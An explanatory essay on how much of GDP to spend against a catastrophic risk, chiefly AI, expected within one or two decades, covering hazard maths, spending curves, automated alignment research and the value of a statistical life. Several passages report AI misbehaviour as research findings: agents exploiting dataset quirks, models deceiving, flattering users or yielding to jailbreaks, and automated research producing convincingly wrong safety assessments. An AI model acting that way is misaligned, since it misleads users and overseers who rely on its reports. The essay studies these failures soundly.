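# How much to spend each year against a catastrophic risk expected within one or two decades

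## What does it mean for a risk to fall within a window of one or two decades?

The economics of catastrophic risk studies how much income people should give up now to reduce the risk of events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and the loss of human control over advanced AI. Economists mostly use ordinary tools, weighing the cost of a safety measure against the value of the lives it should save. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that this standard cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without any special concern for the far future.

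Some of these dangers have a rough timetable. If people build AI systems far more capable than themselves in the next ten or twenty years, much of the danger may fall in those years, and afterwards humanity will either have lost control of them or have learned how to keep it. The most developed model of such a situation is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). It assumes a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of 5 to 20 years, and calculates what share of GDP people should spend during that period to reduce the risk.

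Models of this kind have five inputs. The window (T) is the span of years within which the catastrophe either happens or the danger passes. The baseline risk (δ0) is the probability of catastrophe over the whole window if nobody spends anything on mitigation. A curve describes how far that probability falls as spending rises. The value of survival is usually measured in years of current consumption. The discount rate sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. These inputs determine the spending rate (s), the share of each year's GDP that goes to mitigation during the window.

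### From a ten-year risk to a yearly one

A risk of 1% means little without the period it covers. The standard yearly measure is the hazard rate, which is the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), which models how a regulator might pace AI development, uses monthly hazards. Twelve months at a hazard of 0.01 each add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in those twelve months is 1 − e^(−0.12), or roughly 11%. This is below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if it has not happened in an earlier month.

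If H is the area under the hazard curve over a period, the probability of surviving that period is e^(−H) and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−H). This holds even if the hazard changes over time. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), for example, the hazard rises and falls with technology.

A baseline risk of δ0 over T years corresponds to a constant yearly hazard of −ln(1 − δ0)/T. For 1% over ten years, the hazard is 0.1005% a year, so dividing the risk by the number of years, which gives 0.1%, is accurate enough. For 10% over twenty years, it is 0.527%, while division gives 0.5%. Division fails when the risk is large. Gan's main scenario borrows an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development. The average hazard is then 7.7% a month, nearly double the 4.2% that division gives.

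Two confusions are common. The first is between relative and absolute cuts in risk. A measure that takes a risk from 1% to 0.5% cuts it by half in relative terms and by half a percentage point in absolute terms, and only the absolute figure can go straight into a calculation of lives saved. The second concerns the period over which the risk is measured. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects to arguments that multiply a tiny cut in cumulative risk by all the people who might live over the next billion years. He points out that even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk below about two in a million in every century, which nobody alive today can ensure. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a ten-year window, because the cumulative risk builds up over years that the people paying for mitigation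 can influence.

### Three ways to model the date

A baseline risk leaves open when, inside the window, the catastrophe would strike.

Jones models the risk as a single draw at the end of the window. People spend for T years, and then extinction either happens or doesn't, with a probability that depends on their total spending. Nobody dies before the draw, and money spent in the last year protects as well as money spent in the first. This suits a danger tied to one identifiable step at a roughly known date, or an asteroid whose arrival date is known. It is also the easiest version to solve, because the whole window reduces to one decision.

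Spreading the hazard across the window suits dangers that are present every day, such as a nuclear standoff or laboratories from which a pathogen could escape. The timing of spending then matters. With the 1% risk over ten years, a measure that permanently halves the hazard removes half a percentage point of risk if it starts on the first day, but only a quarter of a point if it starts after year five, because half the exposure has already passed. If the risk were instead a single draw at the end of the window, either start date would remove half a point. Spreading the hazard also brings the loss forward, on average to about the middle of the window, which increases the benefit of preventing it. A forty-year-old with forty years to live has thirty left at the end of a ten-year window (the case Jones works with) but thirty-five at its midpoint, so the average catastrophe destroys about a sixth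 more life.

Modellers can also treat the catastrophe as one possible outcome of a single dangerous event whose date nobody knows. Suppose the chance that people build a certain machine within twenty years is one half, and the chance that it destroys them if they do is one fifth. The baseline risk over the window is then 10%, but the two probabilities can change separately. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing towards human-level AI. In that model, more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival forward, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom once it arrives depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

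An unknown date also changes the value of preparation. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considers two cases, AI within 20 years and AI 20 to 70 years away. The value of a unit of safety work for each case is the probability of that case times the chance that the unit solves the problem. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so with diminishing returns each unit is more likely to be the one that solves the problem. This approach suits a technology whose arrival is the main uncertainty, but the window may end with the risk unresolved. In the example of the machine, there is a 50% chance that it is built after year twenty or never built at all.

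The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state and step risks helps, up to a point, to decide which version fits AI. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there, while a step risk comes from moving to a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. It gives AI as perhaps the clearest step risk, which would favour a single event. Gan includes both kinds of risk. A deployed model has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions, and training a stronger one is dangerous however slowly it happens. Including both seems closer to the truth, so treating AI risk as a single event is a simplification even if the window is right.

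Whether extinction is modelled as an immediate chance or as certain at a later date can reverse the effect of the discount rate. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate how much extinction risk a planner would accept in exchange for very fast AI-driven growth. In one of their calibrations, with growth of 30% a year, cutting the discount rate from 5% to 1% raises the tolerable chance of immediate extinction from 34% to 69%, because a patient planner puts more weight on the wealth that follows survival. If extinction is instead certain but delayed, the same cut makes the planner stricter, and the date must be at least 85 years away rather than 30. Both results assume fairly low risk aversion (θ, the speed at which extra consumption loses value as consumption rises) of 1. At 1.5, the tolerable chance of immediate extinction drops below 0.3% and no longer rises with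 patience, so the reversal is not general.

### Windowed and standing risks

Asteroid impacts are the standard example of a risk without such a window. The risk is spread roughly evenly over time, as the EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* notes, and there is no date after which it will have passed. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, find that an asteroid wider than 140 metres is more likely to hit the Earth than lightning is to strike a given person, and that people could prevent the impact with enough warning. The risk of a natural disaster big enough to end humanity is far lower, at less than one in 870,000 a year according to an estimate cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Even at that upper limit, it would take about 8,700 years for the risk to add up to the 1% that Jones's baseline assumes over ten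 years.

Spending against a windowed risk can stop after T years, but against a standing risk, any protection that needs upkeep lapses when the payments stop. Some protection lasts longer than others, as a catalogue of asteroid orbits stays useful without funding for longer than a deflection team stays ready. At a discount rate of 1%, ten yearly payments of one unit cost about 9.6 units in present terms, while perpetual payments cost 100. Asteroid defence can still be worthwhile because its benefits also recur, but each year's cost is naturally compared with that year's reduction in the hazard. The cost of reducing a windowed risk is instead compared with the value of everything after the window, which a few years of spending help protect.

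The time of perils is the hypothesis that risk is high for a limited period and then low for a long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for its sum over all time to be finite. Growiec and Prettner note that if the hazard is constant, expected survival time is one divided by the hazard. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year would leave humanity about 1,000 years on average, and one of 0.527% about 190. People now alive would lose little if the hazard never ended, since nearly all of them will have died of something else within a century. Whether it ends matters a great deal to anyone who counts later generations, and Thorstad has complained that defenders of the time of perils mostly assert that it will.

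### When to stop spending

Under the rule common to these models, a society should keep spending on prevention until the last unit of consumption it gives up is worth as much as the expected value (an outcome's value times its probability) of the risk that unit removes. Jones derives this rule for a representative person who divides income between consumption and prevention. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, defines welfare as the discounted flow of utility over time, multiplied by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. Mitigation spending lowers the flow a little now and raises the chance that the survival term stays at 1.

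A simple example with round numbers illustrates the rule. A society faces a 1% risk at the end of ten years, and unlimited spending could halve it. Survival at that point is worth 100 years of current consumption. Such figures usually come from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the ten-year discount factor is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so survival is worth about 90 years of consumption today.

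The society can buy safety programmes that each cost 1% of GDP a year for the whole window, or 10% of one year's GDP in total. Each programme removes 40% of the mitigable risk left by the previous ones.

| Programme | Risk removed (percentage points) | Expected benefit (years of consumption) | Cost (years of consumption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
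| Third | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The society should buy the first two programmes but not the third. All three together would bring 0.35 years of benefit for 0.30 years of cost, but the decision depends on marginal value, meaning the benefit of the next programme alone, and the third would add less benefit than it costs. If the society could buy fractions of a programme, it would stop at about 1.6% of GDP. At a discount rate of 5%, the discount factor falls to 0.60, and only the first programme is worth buying.

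Risk aversion, θ, affects the cost column. With θ at 2, a common choice, losing another unit of consumption hurts a person living on 98% of normal consumption about 4% more than it would at full consumption, so θ makes little difference to a budget of 2%. At 70% of normal consumption, the same loss hurts twice as much, so θ counts heavily against very large budgets. Growiec and Prettner warn that in the usual utility function θ also determines how much extinction risk humanity will accept, and nobody knows whether people's taste for smooth consumption is a good guide to that.

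The remaining terms follow from the same example.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigable share (φ) | Fraction of the baseline risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 |
| Effectiveness (ξ) | Fraction of the mitigable risk that one full year of GDP removes | 0.994 |
| Productivity (k) | Rate at which spending erodes the mitigable risk, −ln(1−ξ) per year of GDP | 5.1 |
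| Mitigable loss (B) | Mitigable risk times the discounted value of survival, in years of current consumption | 0.45 |

An effectiveness of 0.994 is very optimistic. Jones's baseline is 0.5, which makes k about 0.7. With that value and the rest of the example unchanged, even the smallest amount of spending would cost more than it brought in.

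## How does spending lower the probability of catastrophe?

That result depends on both k and the shape of the curve linking spending to risk. The example used an exponential curve, on which the first dollar reduces risk the most and each later dollar reduces it slightly less. On other curves, the first dollar may have almost no effect, or reduce risk so much that some spending is always worthwhile.

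### Exponential decline to a floor

Jones writes the risk as

δ(X) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·e^(−kX)

where X is total spending over the window in years of GDP, so that 1% of GDP a year for ten years makes X equal to 0.1. Only the second term responds to money, and every unit of spending removes the same proportion of what is left of it. This would suit a string of safeguards that each catch a fixed share of what got past the others.

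The first unit of spending removes risk at a rate of kφδ0. Multiplying this rate by the discounted value of survival gives kB. Later units always remove less risk than the first, so spending anything is worthwhile only if kB is greater than 1. The value of kB is 2.3 in the earlier example and about 0.3 with Jones's baseline effectiveness.

The elasticity is the percentage by which total risk falls when spending rises by 1%. On this curve it equals kX·φδ0·e^(−kX)/δ(X), which starts at zero, rises, and then falls back towards zero as the mitigable risk runs out. A low elasticity at a tiny budget is therefore not a reason to reject a bigger one. At the best budget in Jones's model, the ratio of prevention spending to consumption equals the elasticity times the remaining risk times the value of survival, so the elasticity matters as much as the size of the risk. Jones's initial rough estimate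 uses an elasticity of 0.01. In the full model it ranges from 0.058, when money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 0.701, when money can remove four fifths. These values follow from the assumed curve, not from measurements.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Much of the money spent on AI risk pays for research, and nobody knows how much research the problem needs. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers a problem that takes D units of resources to solve, where spending any less solves none of it. People don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten, which means roughly that they would give no tenfold range more than a 30% chance of containing D.

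Someone who knows this little about D might think it as likely to lie between 10 and 20 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 2,000. The second range contains a hundred times as many researcher-years, so each is a hundredth as likely to be the one that solves the problem. This is why the marginal return is proportional to 1/z, where z is the amount of work already done.

Suppose the logarithm of D is equally likely to lie anywhere between ln x and ln y. The chance of success once total effort reaches z is then ln(z/x)/ln(y/x), and its derivative, the marginal return, is 1/(z·ln(y/x)). If D lies between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. One extra researcher-year adds 1.1 points after the first ten researcher-years and 0.011 points after the first thousand.

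These chances are estimated before anyone starts. If 1,000 researcher-years of work have already failed to solve the problem, the easier cases are ruled out and all the remaining probability lies between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years. The next researcher-year's chance of success is then 1/(z·ln(y/z)), or 0.043 percentage points, about four times the estimate made before work started. A Pareto distribution, which is a power law without an upper limit on difficulty, gives a similar answer, α/z, where a larger α means that extreme difficulty is less likely. If the problem may have no solution, these figures must be multiplied by the probability that it has one, which plays the same role as the mitigable share φ.

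Taken literally, the model gives a marginal return of zero at zero spending, because no budget below x can succeed. The marginal return jumps to its highest value at x and then declines. The best total budget is B/ln(y/x) if that is at least 2.7 times x. Otherwise, the money spent reaching x outweighs the later gains, and the best budget is zero. The elasticity is φδ0/(δ·ln(y/x)), which changes only slowly with spending.

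The approximation fails when people know something about how difficult the task is. If the task includes 1,000 units of predictable routine work, smaller budgets achieve nothing. If a slow but certain method costs 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when spending reaches that amount.

Returns across a whole field of research can also be roughly logarithmic. In the essay *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt assumes that each tenfold range of difficulty contains a similar number of problems, and that a problem's difficulty is unrelated to the benefit of solving it. Solving all the problems in the next range then takes about ten times as much effort as in the last and brings the same benefit. The approximation is less accurate near the beginning and end of a field. In one of the essay's numerical examples, researchers work in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before.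 Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cuts the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, whereas the logarithmic rule would halve it.

The amount of work in the 1/z rule includes everything others will do before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how many times as many resources safety work would receive in total if AI took more than 20 years to arrive than if it came sooner. The five answers ranged from 1.4 to 30, with a median of 10. If the median is right, a unit of work is ten times as likely to make the difference if AI comes within 20 years.

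### Power laws and S-curves

Under a power law, the amount of risk removed is proportional to X raised to some exponent below 1. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses an exponent of 0.3 to describe how much research a year's spending produces. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. With this exponent, doubling the budget produces 23% more research. The exponent is a guess by Cook, who spent as little as five minutes on some of the model's inputs, and its 90% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6. At the ends of that interval, doubling the budget produces 7% or 52% more research.

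A little evidence from other sciences supports an elasticity near 0.3. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, which covers highly successful researchers at one leading American institution, reports that the elasticity with respect to funding is 0.33 for the number of publications and −0.11 for their quality. Doubling funding would therefore produce about 26% more articles, of slightly lower average quality.

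On a power curve, the marginal return at zero spending is infinite, so some spending is worthwhile however small the risk or however little people value survival. This result reflects a flaw in the formula more than a fact about the world, because the first dollar spent doesn't have an unlimited effect. The elasticity of the risk removed with respect to spending always equals the exponent. Multiplying the exponent by the ratio of risk removed to risk remaining gives the size of the elasticity of the remaining risk.

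The logarithmic rule for a field and the power law both assume that partial progress lowers the probability of catastrophe, which may not be true. If each of ten unsolved problems would almost certainly cause a catastrophe by itself, solving nine of them barely lowers the probability. An S-shaped curve represents such cases. Its marginal return and elasticity both start low, peak in the middle and then fall.

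Cook and Corlouer use such a curve, but it links the chance of success to "preparedness", a combination of research and influence over AI developers, and only indirectly to money. Their results for different starting budgets, with later successes discounted at 2% a year, are:

| Starting budget | Discounted chance of success |
|---|---|
| $4 million | 3.1% |
| $40 million | 4.4% |
| $400 million | 9.2% |
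| $4 billion | 31.7% |
| $40 billion | 66.8% |

Each tenfold increase in spending adds more than the last, as in the lower part of an S-curve, but each extra dollar adds less. Between $4 million and $40 million, each extra $10 million adds about 0.36 percentage points, and between $4 billion and $40 billion it adds about 0.01. This is because the research and influence gained from each extra dollar fall steeply enough to outweigh the S-shape. A small budget achieves little in this model, but an S-curve in preparedness is not enough to show that it is wasted.

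### One programme on four curves

The four curves can give the same risk reduction at one budget and different reductions at all others. In the society from the earlier example, the first safety programme, at 1% of GDP a year, is assumed still to remove 40% of the mitigable risk on every curve. The logarithmic curve spreads the difficulty evenly over four orders of magnitude, which passes the 30% test. The power law has an exponent of 0.3. The S-curve is a logistic function of spending, steepest at about 1.1% of GDP a year. For simplicity, each lost unit of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount.

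| Curve | Benefit of the first $1 | Mitigable risk removed at 0.01% of GDP a year | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 3% | Elasticity at 1% | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $2.30 | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 78% | 0.192 | 1.6% of GDP |
| Logarithmic | $0 | 0% | 15% | 40% | 52% | 0.068 | 0.5% of GDP |
| Power law | Unlimited | 10% | 20% | 40% | 56% | 0.075 | 0.4% of GDP |
| S-curve | $0.19 | 0.04% | 0.5% | 40% | 100% | 0.642 | 1.8% of GDP |

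Even if a government knew exactly how much a budget of 1% of GDP would lower the probability of catastrophe, it couldn't tell whether to halve that budget or nearly double it. It would also need to know how much the probability would change with slightly more or less spending, and the elasticities at that budget differ by a factor of more than nine.

On two of the curves, the return on the first dollar is also a poor guide to whether spending is worthwhile. On the logarithmic curve the first dollar has no benefit, but once spending passes 0.025% of GDP a year, the next dollar brings about $19 of benefit. On the S-curve the first dollar loses 81 cents, and any budget below about 0.7% of GDP a year costs more than its benefits are worth. Yet the best budget on that curve, 1.8%, removes 94% of the mitigable risk and has the largest net benefit in the table. Jones's condition for spending nothing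 compares the benefit of the first unit with its cost. That test is correct for an exponential curve, but it would wrongly rule out all spending on these two.

### Estimates of cost per unit of risk removed

There is very little direct evidence on how much spending lowers the probability of catastrophe. The survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites asked how large the existential risk from AI is. The median answers of 5% or 10% don't measure how much spending would reduce that risk.

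In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a cost-effectiveness model for existential risk projects in general. It measures risk reduction in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and includes twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. Each scenario specifies the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that an effect is good, the size of the reduction if it is good, and the relative size of the harm if it is bad. In the most cautious scenario, the project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and an effect has a 55% chance of being good. A good effect reduces risk by between 0.5 and 5 basis points per $1 billion. After allowing for the chance of harm, the expected reduction is 0.2 basis points per $1 billion.

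Across the model's nine scenarios that are not classed as implausible, spending $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by an expected 0.2 to 7.2 basis points, so removing one basis point costs between $140 million and $5 billion. A project that achieved a reduction of about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion would do roughly ten times as much good per dollar as buying anti-malaria bed nets, counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. The model's inputs are judgements about what seems plausible, partly informed by earlier estimates from people in the field, so the model is useful for working out what follows from a given belief but cannot confirm that belief.

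Jones's baseline is far more pessimistic than the Rethink Priorities scenarios. If spending a full year's GDP removes half of a mitigable risk of 0.5 percentage points, the first dollars reduce risk at a rate of about 35 basis points for each year's GDP spent. With American GDP at about $29 trillion, each basis point costs roughly $840 billion at that rate, between 170 and 6,000 times as much as in those scenarios. Using world GDP would widen the gap.

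Part of the difference could come from the size of the budgets. A logarithmic curve can make the first few billion dollars hundreds of times as productive as the first trillion, but an exponential curve cannot, because it is almost straight at small budgets. Suppose 50 basis points of mitigable risk are spread along four orders of magnitude of difficulty. On a logarithmic curve, another $1 billion then removes about one basis point when total spending has reached $5 billion, but removing one basis point costs $840 billion when total spending has reached about $4.6 trillion. Both estimates could therefore be right for the budgets they describe. But neither is based on an observed fall in risk, so one or both could quite possibly be wrong by orders of magnitude.

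### What safety research produces, and at what price

There are much better measurements of what research on AI alignment produces (alignment means getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend). In some of these studies, AI agents do the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways a weak model could train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people overseeing systems smarter than themselves. Each method's score was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential that it closed.

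Two human researchers spent seven days on the task and recovered 23% of the gap. In a further five days, the agents reached 97%. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including model training. Their best method recovered 94% on new mathematics problems but 47% on coding. A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that the trial was simple and tested only one idea. The company also suggests that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they work with.

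*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Its ten failures include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising training methods for a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes to train the model on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

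The top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

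Agents are still much cheaper than researchers. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, while they paid researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 before the cost of chips, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour proposal. In an early test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% for the released model.

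The effect of a fall in price depends on the response curve. If all safety research became 37 times cheaper, the return on the first dollar would rise 37-fold on an exponential curve. On a power-law curve with an exponent of 0.3, the same money would remove about three times as much risk, up to the mitigable limit. On a logarithmic curve spanning four orders of magnitude, the chance of success would rise by up to 39 percentage points. The full gains are unlikely, because agents can't yet do all the work. If half of the budget pays for work that only people can do, making the other half 37 times cheaper cuts the total price by slightly less than half.

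Choosing what to work on may be one of those things. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for another human. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though they are among the best models at general agentic work. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 already reached 69% on pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions.

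*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a similar weakness outside safety. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human research communities in four areas of computing, and finds that the proposals fall well short of it. In blind reviews, experts marked the proposals down most on their chances of success.

This seems to conflict with another result from Chen and colleagues, who found that giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. That is probably because their agents could use a benchmark to find out which ideas worked. Agents that can test 150 ideas cheaply have little need to judge beforehand which ones are promising. Anthropic makes the same point about its own experiment, and concludes that the bottleneck may shift from having ideas to evaluating them. For questions without a reliable test, agents would still need the judgement that *TASTE*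 measures. So the price of safety research has fallen where there are good benchmarks, but there is much less reason to expect it to fall elsewhere.

### From benchmark scores to the probability of catastrophe

To get a value of k from these results, we would need to know what share of the catastrophic risk comes from the failures that the benchmarks measure, and what share of the improvement lasts once people use the model. If, for example, a fifth of the risk comes from the kind of deception measured and half of the improvement lasts, halving the deception score would cut the total risk by 5%. Chen and colleagues estimate neither share. They note that their evaluations are only proxies for how deployed models behave, and that they didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

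The unmeasured failures may matter more than the measured ones. Some are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and others may appear only when an agent works for days. Researchers can't learn much about those from a 30-minute training run on a small model. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers can't safely test whether a system would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence such as honesty tests. People make systematic errors in such judgements, and training agents to win human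 approval favours the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

Evidence from many tests is also hard to combine. If ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all ten useless, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share more flaws than human research does, since copies of the same model have the same training and data. Ten times as many studies could therefore add much less than ten times as much assurance.

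In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but with alignment the first clear sign of one might be the catastrophe itself. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence for any particular k. Training that makes models less deceptive in every available test still probably helps to some extent, and the research could have a large effect on the risk that nobody can measure.

### Safety spending that speeds up the danger

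All the curves so far rest on the assumption that more spending never raises the probability of catastrophe. Critics argue that some safety work speeds up the technology it is meant to make safe. Training a model to hallucinate less, for instance, makes it more useful to paying customers, whose money funds the next model. Cook and Corlouer mention that large safety budgets may also draw attention to AI and so attract more investment in its capabilities.

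They reply that more capable AI speeds up safety research in turn, and on balance they expect the omission to make little difference to their results. The experiments with automated researchers support part of this, because such cheap safety work was impossible until the agents were good enough to do it. But the benefit is greatest for problems with good benchmarks, and faster AI progress leaves less time for the other problems. Another reply is that safety money adds little to what companies already spend on capabilities, so it can't speed up that work much, but it may be a large addition to safety research funding. This is more convincing for work with no commercial use, such as testing for rare failures, than for work that directly improves a product.

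If the first safety programme in the example also speeds up AI, and this raises the remaining risk by a tenth, the risk ends at 0.88% instead of 0.8%. The benefit falls from 0.18 years of consumption to 0.108, just above the cost of 0.10. If the side effect raises the remaining risk by more than about 11%, the programme is no longer worth funding.

In the Rethink Priorities scenarios, a project that affects the risk has either a 10% or a 45% chance of raising it, for whatever reason. In two otherwise identical scenarios, increasing that chance from 10% to 45% cuts the expected reduction in risk from 7.2 to 3.5 basis points per $1 billion. The project still lowers the risk on average at 45%, because in the model the harm from a project that backfires is at most 60% as large as the benefit would have been.

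## What is survival worth to the people now alive?

To set a budget, a planner needs to know how much risk the spending would remove and what survival is worth. The worked example valued survival at about 90 years of current consumption in today's terms. Economists derive such figures from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which governments already use to judge road-safety rules and pollution limits.

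In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. This doesn't mean that anyone would pay $10 million to save a particular person from certain death.

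### Where the figure comes from

Much of the evidence comes from wages. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,000 more than an otherwise similar job, the workers who take it have a VSL of about $10 million. Economists also look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or simply ask them in surveys. US agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

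A serious weakness of surveys is that people's answers often depend little, if at all, on the size of the risk reduction. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) cites an analysis of 405 VSL studies, of which fewer than 20% found even a weak dependence. Someone who would pay $100 for a cut of 1 in 100,000, and also $100 for a cut of 1 in 10,000, has a VSL of $10 million according to the first answer and $1 million according to the second.

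The US Department of Health and Human Services uses a central value of $14.1 million per statistical life for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $12.2 million for 2021 after adjusting for prices and incomes. Jones's $10 million is therefore on the low side, and using the current official figures would raise the value of survival by about 40%. Even if analysts agreed about the risk, their estimates could differ by a factor of three within the health department's range.

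Not every agency still applies the VSL to all its rules. In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the costs of regulation are also uncertain, yet EPA still counts them. A government that left out uncertain benefits would never spend anything on catastrophic risk, because all the benefits of that spending are uncertain.

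### From a statistical life to a share of GDP

At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American. Jones points out that this is more than a year of GDP per head, about $85,000. People can sensibly give up more than a year's income because they are protecting the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the $100,000 comes to about 6–12% of GDP a year, and Jones gives a rounded figure of 5–10%.

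This amount is a ceiling on the budget. People who paid that much to remove the whole risk would be no better off than if they had kept the money and the risk, so the best budget must be lower. If spending can remove only half of the risk, the ceiling halves too.

In the units of the worked example, $10 million is about 180 years of the average American's consumption. After allowing for discounting and the years of life people will have lived by the end of the window, Jones's baseline value of survival is about 120 years in today's terms, a third more than the 90 years in the example.

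### Shulman and Thornley's ten-year programme

Jones cites Posner (2004) and Matheny (2007) as forerunners who used the value of life to argue that people should pay a great deal to avoid existential risks. Shulman and Thornley also cite both, but they object to Matheny's counting all future generations and then judging the result by the cost-effectiveness thresholds of ordinary policy. A government that funded everything passing such a test would spend far more than most of its citizens would accept.

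Their own calculation counts only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and use published estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if it is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

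Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect ten years of all this to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least five ninths of that. The rest is multiplication:

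| Step | Cautious case | Central case |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| VSL | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Value before discounting | $1.27 trillion | $10.8 trillion |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Value after ten years of discounting | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Ratio of benefit to cost | 1.6 | just over 20 |

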